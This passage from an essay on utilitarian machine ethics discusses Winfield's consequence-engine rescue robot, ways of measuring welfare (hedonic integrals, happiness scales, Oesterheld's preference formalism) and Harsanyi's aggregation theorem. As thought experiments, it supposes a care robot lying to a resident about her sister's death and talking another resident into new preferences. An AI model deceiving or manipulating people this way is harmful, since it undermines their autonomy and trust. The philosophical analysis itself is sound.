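One of those two efforts, *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), was the forerunner of the robot with the Ethical Layer. It used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena measuring 220 by 180 centimetres, with a "hole" 60 centimetres square that existed only in software. Robot A could detect the hole. Robot H, which stood in for a human, could not, but it swerved to avoid obstacles, so A could save it by driving into its path.

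A chose its moves with what Winfield and colleagues call a consequence engine. Every half second, a simulator predicted what would happen to A and H over the next ten seconds if A made each of about 30 possible moves. Each move was to a point on a grid that the researchers had laid over the area around the hole and A's destination. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 30 moves for ten seconds each.

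They use a simpler example to explain the choice of move. A person is walking towards a hole, and the robot has four options. Each outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The last column adds the two scores, although their robot did not.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | 8 |
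| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Under their rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move least dangerous to the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person, which is unpleasant but much better than falling into the hole. With 30 moves to compare, they replaced the hand-written scores with a formula. The formula favoured moves towards A's destination, but more strongly favoured moves towards another robot when the simulation showed that robot in danger.

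On its own, A always got around the hole. When H was heading for the hole, A intercepted it in every run and then continued to its destination. The researchers then added a third robot, H2, and started H and H2 at equal distances from the hole, both pointing towards it. In 33 runs, A saved both robots three times, one of them 16 times, and neither 14 times. In one of the failures, A went for both robots at once and arrived too late for either, which Winfield (2014) describes as "really great dithering" in *On internal models, part 2*.

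The successes were mostly luck. The robots never started in exactly the same places at the same time, so the simulation sometimes detected danger to H or H2 slightly before the other, and A went to that one first. If A finished quickly enough, it could go back for the other. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they left it out because they thought it needed an ethical justification, not just an engineering one.

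Utilitarianism supplies that justification. Saving H is as good as saving H2, and either is better than saving neither, so A may as well toss a coin. But A would also have to stick to the result. It re-ran its simulations every half second with no memory of the previous decision, so a fresh coin toss each time could have sent it back and forth just as badly. A's options were only places to move to, so it couldn't choose an act such as "go to H and stay with it until it is safe", even if that act was best.

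With one human present, the robot's rule is fairly close to utilitarianism with safety as a proxy for welfare. In the four-move example, adding the scores leads to the same choice as the rule, since 8 is the lowest sum. The two methods disagree if a collision would destroy the robot, for a score of 10, and reduce the human's danger only from 10 to 9. The rule sends the robot into the collision, while adding the scores favors standing still, with a sum of 10 against 19. A utilitarian would probably side with the rule here, because an e-puck has no welfare and its score should not count, apart from what the damage costs its owner.

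With more than one human, the rule is much less close to utilitarianism because it has no way of trading one person's danger against another's. Suppose one move leaves one person with a danger score of 10, and another move leaves three people with scores of 4 each. A utilitarian who trusted the scores would compare 10 with 12 and choose the first move, but the published rule gives no answer. The robot also ignored everything except danger, so a person's enjoyment of an undisturbed walk would count for nothing against a tiny gain in safety. It used a single prediction for each move instead of several outcomes with probabilities. It assumed that H would keep going in a straight line, and corrected its prediction at the next update if H did not.

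The consequence engine ran alongside the robot's ordinary controller and only blocked moves it predicted would turn out badly, as Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* explains. That suits a safety device, but an act utilitarian has to pick the best act, not just rule out bad ones. Winfield claims only that the robot is "minimally ethical". *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a post on the same site, argues that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so a robot that predicts them can take account of one kind of moral consideration. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the robot can find the right act all things considered.

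### Who supplied the inputs

The next table shows which of the five inputs came from the programs and which came from the people behind them. The Utilibot column describes the design, since there was no robot.

| Input | Jeremy | Utilibot 1.0 | Rescue robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | People: the user types them in | Both: designers list the tasks and actions, and the program assembles plans from them | People: researchers lay out the grid of moves |
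| Forecasts | People: the user picks one of three likelihoods | Both: the program calculates them from sensor readings and from probabilities that experts supply | Mostly the program: it simulates each move in a model of the arena that researchers wrote |
| Beings who count | People: the user names them | People: the designer allows one user | People: researchers decide which robots stand for humans |
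| Welfare numbers | People: the user picks labels and the programmers assign the codes | Both: the program reads vital signs, and the designer sets the scale | Both: the program scores each predicted outcome with the researchers' danger formula |
| Way of adding | People: the programmers chose a sum with equal weights | Not needed across people, because only one counts | People: researchers put humans before the robot, with no rule for weighing one human against another |

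The programs' main contribution was forecasting, but the rescue robot did this so well because its world was a nearly empty rectangle. Its model of the arena was fixed in advance, so it could not have responded to a change there. No program in the table worked out for itself who should count or how much a harm mattered. All three designs are still good evidence on the coding test, since the decision rule was the easy part of each, but only the rescue robot provides any evidence about conduct.

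### Later systems

Designers have mostly kept this division of labour. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Krening that makes it explicit. A person lists the possible actions and their consequences and gives each consequence a value according to how good or severe it is. The program then finds the best sequence of actions using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run total value of each action in each state. Krening calls this arrangement a human-machine team. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) found that studies applying reinforcement learning to machine ethics had become more common only in the last few years.

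In their survey, Zhong and colleagues report that some papers on act utilitarianism never specify how to determine utility. Researchers who do specify this often use health or the number of deaths, and they favour life-or-death examples because these are less ambiguous. The survey's own definition of act utilitarianism refers to the best outcome "for the majority involved", which echoes "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", a slogan Bentham gave up.

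Some of the systems the survey lists as utilitarian are utilitarian mainly in that they add up scores. A home robot that Van Dang and colleagues described in 2017 decides whether to carry out an order for food by scoring each possible action from −5 to 5 on each of Asimov's three laws and choosing the action with the highest total. The laws concern harm to humans, obedience and the robot's own survival, in that order of priority, but adding the scores does not preserve that order. Suppose serving a diabetic resident a large dessert scores −3 for harm and +5 for obedience, while refusing scores +3 and −5. Serving totals 2 and refusing totals −2, so the robot serves the dessert. The designers could prevent this by choosing different scores. A utilitarian would not score obedience separately, since obeying an order matters only if it makes someone's life go better.

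*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) gives a more recent example, a rescue agent that may leave its user's task and pick up other victims nearby if that improves overall utility. An "amoral" version of the agent just carries out the task. The utilitarian version considers a detour only when its next step is a movement and it still has room to carry someone. Because of these practical limits on its search, the agent examines only a few convenient departures from its orders, while the theory requires it to compare everything it could do.

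Zhong and colleagues find that systems built on numerical values tend to be easier to turn into prototypes than other top-down designs. However, nearly half of the top-down papers in the survey, utilitarian or not, contain no evaluation. Similarly, Tolmeijer and colleagues found in 2020 that over half of the systems they reviewed had either no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. Only 27% of those systems could process their input automatically; the rest needed someone to prepare it by hand.

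The welfare numbers remain the weakest part of these programs. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) cites Utilibot as an example of maximising expected utility, and objects that this approach assumes people can score every outcome with a single number, though there is no clear or agreed way to do so. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that researchers can simply count the survivors in trolley problems. In other situations, a designer has to choose a measure of happiness or well-being, and that choice can change the decision.

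## Turning one being's happiness into a number

Before a program can score how well someone's life is going, its designer has to decide what makes a life go well. Computer scientists often skip that step. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) observe that their field uses "utility" as a proxy for how good things are for a person, and that defining it causes many of the difficulties.

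### Three accounts of welfare

Philosophers mostly defend one of three accounts of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Preference theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think certain things, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

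How a lie affects someone's welfare depends on what welfare is. Suppose Vera, a frail resident, asks her care robot whether her sister has died, and the robot falsely says no. Vera never finds out. If welfare is pleasure, the lie spares her grief and does her no harm. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, her wish that her sister be alive is unsatisfied whatever the robot says, and the lie also frustrates her wish to know. If welfare is a list of goods that includes knowledge, the lie makes her worse off in one way even if she would rather not have known.

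The three accounts also require different measurements. A hedonist's program has to measure how Vera feels. A preference theorist's program has to determine what she wants and then check whether she got it, which can require data about places she will never see. A list theorist's program has to measure every item on the list and also needs a rate for trading one item against another.

### Pleasure as the area under a curve

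Bentham listed seven things to consider when measuring a pleasure: its intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, fecundity (the chance that more pleasure will follow), purity (the chance that pain will not follow) and extent (the number of people it reaches). Most of these belong to other parts of the utilitarian formula. Certainty, fecundity and purity are part of forecasting, extent is counted when the program adds across people, and nearness matters only to someone who discounts the future. Of the remaining two, duration can be measured with a clock, but intensity has no obvious unit, and the five labels used by the program Jeremy did not provide one.

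In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined the missing instrument, a "hedonimeter" that would continuously trace the height of a person's pleasure as a curve. The amount of happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line. Nobody has built one, but the psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived the idea a century later. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, called the height of the curve "instant utility" and proposed to value an episode by the integral

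U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

where u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t and T is the length of the episode. Ten minutes at +3 followed by five minutes at −4 comes to 30 − 20 = 10. A person's "objective happiness" over a period is the average height of the curve, U divided by T.

The integral makes sense only if a single number can describe each moment. Kahneman argues that the brain constantly rates its current state as good or bad, and that one value per moment is useful even though separate systems may produce the good and the bad. The scale also needs a true zero, which Kahneman places at "neither pleasant nor unpleasant". Without one, comparisons between episodes of different lengths are arbitrary. Five minutes at −2 total −10, which is better than the −20 for ten minutes at −2, but adding 5 to every reading changes the totals to 15 and 30, making the longer episode better. The units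 have to be equal, so that a minute at −8 is exactly as bad as two minutes at −4. The order of the moments must not matter either, so a day that starts badly and improves is worth the same as one with the same moments in reverse.

In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) proposes two conditions for using the integral to judge an episode. The measurement must capture everything relevant about how each moment feels, and the episode must be independent of any others that might be combined with it. A painful physiotherapy session fails the independence condition because its purpose is to let the patient walk later.

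Intensity has no unit of its own, but duration could in principle supply one. If a patient judges one minute at level 8 to be as bad as two minutes at level 7, then 8 should count for twice as much as 7, even though the ratings differ by only one point. This works only if people take proper account of duration when they judge their own pain, and there is good evidence that they don't.

### Felt pain and remembered pain

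Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but stayed unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials and the hand used for each. During each trial the students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. Afterwards they chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. In a second version without the dial, 24 of 37 did.

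At the 60-second mark, the average discomfort was almost the same in both trials, 8.44 in the short one and 8.34 in the long one. Over the extra half minute it fell by 2.65, to about 5.7. If it fell steadily, the extra time added roughly 30 × 7 = 210 point-seconds of discomfort, so the long trial is worse by Kahneman's integral. The students' choices fit a different formula, the average of the worst moment and the last. That gives about 8.4 for the short trial and (8.3 + 5.7) / 2 = 7.0 for the long one. It also explains why some students did not prefer the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort dropped by at least 2 points, 17 preferred it, while the 11 who felt little or no relief split almost evenly.

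Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they made little use of this when choosing. The researchers also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to stay in the slowly warming water, which seems right.

Asking an expert observer does not help much. Kahneman and colleagues also describe a study of colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The patients' later ratings depended on the worst and final moments, with no detectable effect of length. The doctors and nurses present rated the patients' discomfort in the same way. A program trained on such overall ratings would probably learn to neglect duration too, and so might a language model trained to score written descriptions of experiences.

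A robot assisting at the procedure would therefore have to choose between felt and remembered pain. In *Preferring more pain to less*, Perrett (1999) asks whether doctors should add an interval of milder pain at the end so that patients remember the procedure as less painful, and argues that the experiments raise no serious ethical dilemma. The robot should add the interval if the memory counts, but not if only the feelings during the procedure do.

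The conflict is smaller than it looks when the memory has later effects, because people feel those effects too. Suppose a harsher memory makes a patient spend an hour dreading her next appointment, at one point below neutral. The dread amounts to 3,600 point-seconds, far more than the 210 that a gentler ending would add. A rule that counts only felt happiness could then recommend the extra pain, provided the designer defined the episode broadly enough to include the dread. When the memory has no such effects, the designer has to decide whether felt or remembered happiness counts as welfare, because "produce the most happiness" doesn't specify which. Kahneman's own view shifted, and in a 2018 interview he still called momentary happiness important but said that most people are not interested in it and care more about being satisfied with their lives as they remember them.

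### Stretching the scale

No instrument measures happiness, so the easiest way to get a number is to ask for one. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, which defends a utilitarian machine for patient care, suggests that scoring welfare may be no harder than rating pain for a doctor on a scale from 1 to 10. Patients find that question frustrating, but most of them give an answer.

Happiness ratings are easy to collect, but the size of the steps between them is unknown. Suppose Ana rates her life at 5 out of 10, and a treatment has an even chance of taking her to 9 or down to 2. If all the steps are equal, the treatment has an expected score of 5.5, above her current 5, and she should have it. But perhaps the steps below 5 are larger than the steps above it, so that her 2, 5 and 9 stand for real amounts of 0, 5 and 7. The order of her ratings is the same, but the treatment's expected score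 is now 3.5, and she should refuse it.

The same sums apply to groups. If both residents of one care home answer 5, and the residents of another answer 2 and 9, then which home is happier on average depends on how we stretch the scale. No stretching can reverse the ranking if, for any amount of happiness, at least as large a share of the higher-ranked group reaches it. The economists Bond and Lang (2014) argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that survey data can almost never show that this condition holds. In one of their examples, two groups answer a three-point question.

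| Group | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| B | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Group A has the higher average however we number the three answers, as long as happier answers get higher numbers. But people who give the same answer are not all equally happy. Suppose that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and that everyone starts to say "pretty happy" at 0 and "very happy" at 1. The curves that fit these answers have an average of −0.18 for group A and −0.14 for group B, so B is happier on average. A's answers imply a wider spread, which lowers its average because more than half of each group is below 0.

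Replacing every person's happiness x with eˣ keeps everybody in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of eˣ is e^(μ + σ²/2), which comes to 2.23 for group A and 1.59 for group B, so A is ahead again. The survey can't show whether x or eˣ is the real amount of happiness, because both produce the same answers. Bond and Lang prove that unless the two spreads are exactly equal, some stretching of the top or bottom of the scale always reverses the result. The argument already assumes that everybody answers honestly and uses the scale in the same way, so better questionnaires would not solve the problem. In the published version of *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research, using transformations they consider plausible.

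One reply is that the answers behave like real measurements. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia over 20 years or more. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health predicted moving, separating, leaving the job or going into hospital by the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction number predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables that included income, education and marital status, though some margins were tiny. Each extra point of satisfaction also went with a roughly equal fall in the chance of leaving.

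This shows that the answers carry information, which Bond and Lang never denied, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the steps. A straight line between answers and quitting shows equal steps in happiness only if quitting also responds to happiness in a straight line, and nobody knows that it does. Two curves could cancel out to produce the straight line. But that would be something of a coincidence across several areas of life and three countries, so the finding makes extreme stretching less likely.

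More recently, Kaiser and Lepinteur tried to measure the stretching directly in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026). They surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States, who rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and then dragged sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The researchers scored the result from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole distance. The average was about 0.17 among people who passed attention and comprehension checks, and over a third said they had meant the steps to be equal. Sliders can only show how people think they used the scale, but when the researchers compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, they got a similar figure of about 0.14.

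Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. If they allowed any stretching that kept the numbers in order, they could reverse the direction of about 60% of the estimates. With no more stretching than people typically reported, they could reverse about 25%, but almost none of the main findings that were originally statistically significant. So Bond and Lang are right that such reversals are possible, but most well-supported findings about what makes people more or less satisfied probably hold.

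A utilitarian program needs the size of a change in happiness as well as its direction. Going from 3 to 4 and going from 7 to 9 are both improvements however the scale is stretched, but the second is worth twice the first only if the steps are equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur find that relative sizes are fragile even under mild stretching. For example, the amount of income that would make up for losing a job varies substantially. The utilitarian formula depends on such ratios whenever it weighs one effect against another, such as a broken night against a smoke injury.

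### Defining what a being wants

Economists have long had doubts about measuring feelings. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* recounts how they came to use "utility" to mean preferences instead of happiness, and largely stopped trying to measure feelings until the 1970s. Preferences look easier to observe because people act on them.

Measuring satisfied preferences is also different from measuring happiness. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference as satisfied when what the person wants is actually the case, whether or not they know it or feel fulfilled. If Ben wants his daughter to be safe abroad and she is, his preference is satisfied even if he is sick with worry. A perfect hedonimeter would not detect that.

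The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that preferences suit machine ethics particularly well. People usually object to a moral machine by describing something awful it would do and adding that nobody wants that. Oesterheld replies that if nobody wants it, a machine that satisfies preferences will not do it. This answers the objection only if literally nobody wants the outcome. A machine that adds up preferences can still do something awful that a few people hate and many mildly want. It also needs accurate information about what people want.

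Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to define this without starting from a list of people and their preferences. The setting is a cellular automaton, a simple artificial universe made of cells. Each cell is in one of a few states, and a fixed rule determines the next state of the whole universe from the present one. A history h is the complete sequence of the universe's states, and a structure s is the pattern on any finite set of cells at a time step i. No pattern is labelled as a person, so Oesterheld has to infer preferences from the patterns themselves.

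It does this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence. Each hypothesis is a utility function u, which gives every possible history a number. The evidence is that structure s exists at step i:

P(u | s@i) = P(s@i | u) × P(u) / P(s@i)

P(u) is the probability of the goal before looking at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for goals that take less code to describe. P(s@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen this structure. It is high when the structure is unusually good at bringing u about. It is low when countless other structures would do just as well, so a creature does not count as wanting disorder merely because disorder increases around it, as it does everywhere. P(s@i) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The welfare of the structure is then

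Σᵤ P(u | s@i) × u(h)

Suppose a pattern tends to drift towards bright cells, and we consider only two goals, light and darkness, which we initially treat as equally likely. An agent who wanted light would choose this pattern with probability 0.08, and one who wanted darkness with probability 0.02. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability of 0.8 that the pattern wants light and 0.2 that it wants darkness. Suppose also that a bright history is worth 10 to a light-seeker and 0 to a dark-seeker, and a dark history is worth the reverse. Weighted by these probabilities, the pattern's welfare is 8 in the bright history and 2 in the dark one.

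The definition calculates a history's total by adding up the welfare of every structure at every time step, including rocks and random clumps of cells. Oesterheld expects rocks and clumps to get high probabilities only for utility functions that give every history the same value, which cannot affect any choice. If that works, the definition supplies two of the formula's five inputs, the beings who count and their welfare numbers. It leaves open how to put different beings on a common scale.

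Nobody can run this definition as a program, as Oesterheld says. A 10 by 10 grid contains 2¹⁰⁰ sets of cells, about 10³⁰, and the program would have to examine each one as a structure at every step. For each structure, it would have to go through every possible utility function, and there are infinitely many. The suggested way of favouring simple goals is provably impossible to compute, even with unlimited time. The sum over all of history may be infinite, or may depend on the order of its terms. To use the definition in the real world, somebody would also have to translate it into physics and supply the state of every particle.

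The definition isn't quite complete either, because what a rational agent would choose depends on which decision theory is correct, and philosophers disagree about that. It may also have flaws that nobody can find without computing it. For example, Oesterheld mentions that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. The definition is best understood as a precise statement of what a program would have to approximate.

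*Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) adapts the method to happiness. It treats a happy being as one that believes its preferences are satisfied, and replaces u(h), the value of the actual history, with the value one would expect from examining the being's own physical state. The lie would then raise Vera's welfare, because her brain would contain evidence that her sister was alive. But people often don't believe what their evidence supports. In Oesterheld's example, Bob knows accident statistics that imply a 0.01% chance of dying in a car crash next year, but feels as safe as if the chance were 0.0001%. The formula uses the statistics, so it rates Bob as less happy than he is.

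### Mistaken and manipulated preferences

Even perfect knowledge of someone's preferences might be a bad guide to their welfare. Suppose Ben wants to drink from a bottle that he thinks contains lemonade, but it contains drain cleaner. Drinking it would harm him. Harsanyi proposed counting only the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. This works well for the bottle. In harder cases, the program has to predict what a hypothetical Ana or Ben who knew everything relevant would want.

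Some mistakes are about the person's own feelings. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, note that people underestimate how much they will get used to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Ana might long to live by the sea because she imagines the view and forgets that she will stop noticing it. To correct her preference, the program would have to forecast how she would feel there, which would require the measure of feeling that preferences were meant to replace. The students who chose the longer cold-water trial did so just after going through both trials, even though the longer one hurt more.

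Manipulation is a more serious problem for a machine, because it can satisfy someone's wishes by changing the person instead of the world. Suppose the robot cannot move Ana to the sea, but over a year it can talk her into wanting only her present flat, where she lives for another 40 years. Oesterheld's sum counts Ana at every time step. For one year she is a structure that wants the sea, and for 40 years she is one that wants the flat and has it. Her old wish still counts against the outcome, because her earlier utility function applies to the whole of history, but 40 years of contentment will normally outweigh it.

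A designer could tell the program to count only the preferences people had before it interfered. But then teaching Ana to enjoy the piano could never count as improving her life. The program would need a way to tell education from manipulation, and it could not do this by measuring how well her new preferences are satisfied.

A list of goods avoids this problem, since persuading Ana not to care about friendship would leave her with just as few friends. It may also be the easiest account to start programming. Utilibot's scale of vital signs was in effect a list with one item, health. With two items, the designer needs an exchange rate between them. If Vera's grief counts as −5 and knowing the truth about her sister counts as +4, the robot should lie to her, but if the truth counts as +6, it should tell her. Vera's feelings and wants can't settle which figure is correct, because the list is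 supposed to apply regardless of what she feels or wants.

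## Comparing and adding welfare across beings

Once a designer has chosen an account of welfare and found a number for each person under each option, a utilitarian program adds up the numbers for each option. Computer scientists routinely do this, and Burton and colleagues observe that they treat the sum of individual utilities as social welfare, often without considering other ways to think about the social good. But adding one person's 6 to another person's 3 makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of welfare for both.

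### A common unit and sometimes a common zero

*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) begins with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. Suppose the concert would take a cheerful friend from 8 to 9 and a gloomy friend from 2 to 5. The gloomy friend should get the ticket, because a gain of 3 is bigger than a gain of 1. If the owner had measured the gloomy friend's welfare from a different zero and written 102 and 105, the gain would still be 3. A sum over a fixed group of people therefore needs a common unit but not a common zero. Rawls's maximin rule needs comparable levels of welfare rather than comparable gains, because it depends only on how well off the worst-off person is.

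The unit used to measure welfare can determine which option a program chooses. Suppose a council's program must choose what to build on a vacant plot, and only two neighbours care, Ann and Ben (not the Ben with the smoke alarm). The table shows their welfare numbers, first as given and then rescaled so that each person's worst option is 0 and best option is 1.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum | Ann, rescaled | Ben, rescaled | Rescaled sum |
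|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tennis court | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: garden | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| C: workshop | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The tennis court has the highest total on the raw numbers, and the garden has the highest on the rescaled numbers. If one of Ben's points is worth k of Ann's, the totals are 10 for the tennis court, 6 + 3k for the garden and 4k for the workshop. The tennis court's total is highest when k is below 4/3, the garden's when k is between 4/3 and 6, and the workshop's when k is above 6. Adding the raw numbers sets k at 1, and rescaling sets it at 2.5.

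Rescaling is correct if Ann and Ben have equally much at stake between their best and worst options. It has some appeal as a voting rule, because it gives everyone an equal say, but it is a poor measure of welfare. If the tennis court would save Ann from a serious illness and the workshop would save Ben a short walk, rescaling would treat the two stakes as equal. It also makes the result depend on options nobody would choose. If we add a rubbish dump worth 0 to Ann and −30 to Ben, Ben's scale runs from −30 to 4, and his rescaled numbers for A, B and C become about 0.88, 0.97 and 1. The tennis court now wins with 1.88, against 1.57 for the garden.

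To justify a value of k, a utilitarian needs a reason to think it matches the real sizes of Ann's and Ben's gains. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends such comparisons using Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If Ann could notice 20 such steps between the workshop and the tennis court, and Ben could notice 8, then each point stands for two steps for both of them and the raw numbers are right. If Ben could also notice 20, the rescaled numbers are right. This method settles the question only for someone who accepts that a barely noticeable step matters equally to everyone, and it would give more weight to a person who notices finer differences.

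### Robbins's objection and a reply

The economist Lionel Robbins made the best-known objection to interpersonal comparison in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Ann and Ben can each examine their own feelings but not the other's. Suppose one designer assumes that they are equally capable of happiness, and another assumes that Ann feels everything twice as strongly as Ben. The designers could agree about everything Ann and Ben say and do and still disagree about k. On Robbins's view, choosing between these assumptions is a value judgement, so economists cannot present the choice as a scientific finding.

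An article on Mises Wire points out that Robbins, contrary to a common reading, did not rule such comparisons out as meaningless. In a 1938 comment, reprinted in Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". The implications are larger for a machine, because a utilitarian program needs a value of k before it can choose anything, while an economist can describe the options and leave the value judgement to a minister.

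Harsanyi replies that people's feelings have causes. Ann and Ben get different amounts of satisfaction from a tennis court because of their genes, education and experience. If the same psychological laws apply to everyone, a single function V(position, characteristics) gives the utility that any person would get in any position. We know very little about V, so our comparisons will often be wrong, especially when we judge people whose backgrounds are unlike our own. These errors do not make the comparisons meaningless. Harsanyi admits, however, that if a group of people claim to love some obscure kind of abstract art that he does not enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves.

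This is a good reply to anyone who thinks comparisons are meaningless, but it only partly answers Robbins. A version of V that doubled all of Ann's feelings would predict the same behaviour as one that did not, so we can't tell from the evidence which is right. The best reason to prefer the version without the doubling is that nothing about Ann would explain why her feelings were twice as strong. We reason in much the same way when we assume that other people's toothaches feel like ours. That assumption is reasonable for two people with similar brains, but much less so for a person and a hen.

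More data would not solve the problem for a learning program, because Ben's choices stay the same however the designer scales his numbers. The designer could train the program on people's comparisons, such as a nurse's judgement about which patient is suffering more, but the program would learn only how nurses make comparisons.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Even with a common unit, utilitarians have to explain why we should add welfare instead of, for example, giving extra weight to the worst off. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham tells the reader to sum welfare but never defends doing so, and that Mill is not explicit about summing. *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) supplied an argument for adding, now known as the aggregation theorem. It concerns a fixed group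 of people and a set of gambles, each of which assigns probabilities to outcomes. Greaves's version has three premises.

1. The ranking of gambles as better or worse overall meets the consistency conditions of expected utility theory.
2. For each person, the ranking of gambles as better or worse for that person meets the same conditions.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this a Pareto principle.)

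It follows that the overall value of an outcome o can be written as

W(o) = a₁u₁(o) + a₂u₂(o) + … + aₙuₙ(o)

where uᵢ is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function that represents what is good for person i, and every weight aᵢ is positive.

The example of the plot shows why the premises lead to a sum. Suppose the council tosses a coin to choose between the tennis court and the workshop, which gives Ann an expected utility of 5 and Ben 2. Suppose also that a compromise would give them 5 and 2 for certain. The coin toss and the compromise are equally good for each of them, so by premise 3 they are equally good overall. By premise 1, the value of the coin toss is halfway between the values of the tennis court and the workshop, so the value of the compromise must be halfway too. A rule that gave the compromise a bonus for being fairer would put it above halfway and so violate one of the premises.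 Harsanyi proved that only weighted sums satisfy the premises in every case.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. An egalitarian may prefer the compromise because the coin toss is certain to leave one neighbour with nothing. This contradicts premise 3, because neither neighbour has any reason of their own to prefer the compromise. Others doubt that premise 1 applies to the overall ranking. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two equally needy patients. If giving it to either patient would be equally good, premise 1 implies that tossing a coin is no better than picking one, yet the coin toss seems fairer.

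A designer who accepts all the premises still doesn't know what to build on the plot, because k = 1, k = 2 and k = 7 all satisfy them but select the tennis court, the garden and the workshop respectively. Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012) therefore describes Harsanyi's results as a basis for "weighted utilitarian" rules. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, agrees. The weights are easy to overlook because a designer can hide them in the numbers, as with the robot that favoured Ana, so that the formula looks like a plain sum. According to Harsanyi, how much we know about the individuals determines whether the weights are objective or depend on personal value judgements.

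Adding a premise that swapping two people's positions makes no difference overall would make the weights equal. But to apply it, a program would have to determine when Ben is doing exactly as well as Ann was, which already requires the comparison. Harsanyi's other argument, about what a rational person would choose with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone, has the same gap. An observer who might be Ann or Ben has to decide whether it is better to be Ann with a tennis court or Ben with a workshop.

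### Whether gambles measure welfare

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which Weymark later developed. Harsanyi derives utilities from preferences over gambles. If Ben finds the garden exactly as good as a 75% chance of the workshop and a 25% chance of the tennis court, his utilities for A, B and C are 0, 3 and 4, apart from the choice of unit and zero. But perhaps the garden gives him only half as much welfare as the workshop, and he rates the gamble no higher than the garden because he dislikes risk. His welfare numbers would then be 0, 2 and 4.

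The two sets of numbers give the same order but may give different best choices. If one of Ben's points counts for 1.5 of Ann's, the garden beats the tennis court by 10.5 to 10 on the numbers from gambles, but the tennis court wins by 10 to 9 on the welfare numbers. If Sen is right, Harsanyi proved something about adding attitudes to gambles, not about adding welfare, which is what utilitarianism does.

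Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse this objection without examining it further, while those who worked along utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it. Harsanyi replied that a planner who maximises a weighted sum of these utilities but refuses to call them welfare is a utilitarian in disguise. This reply doesn't explain why the planner should use these utilities.

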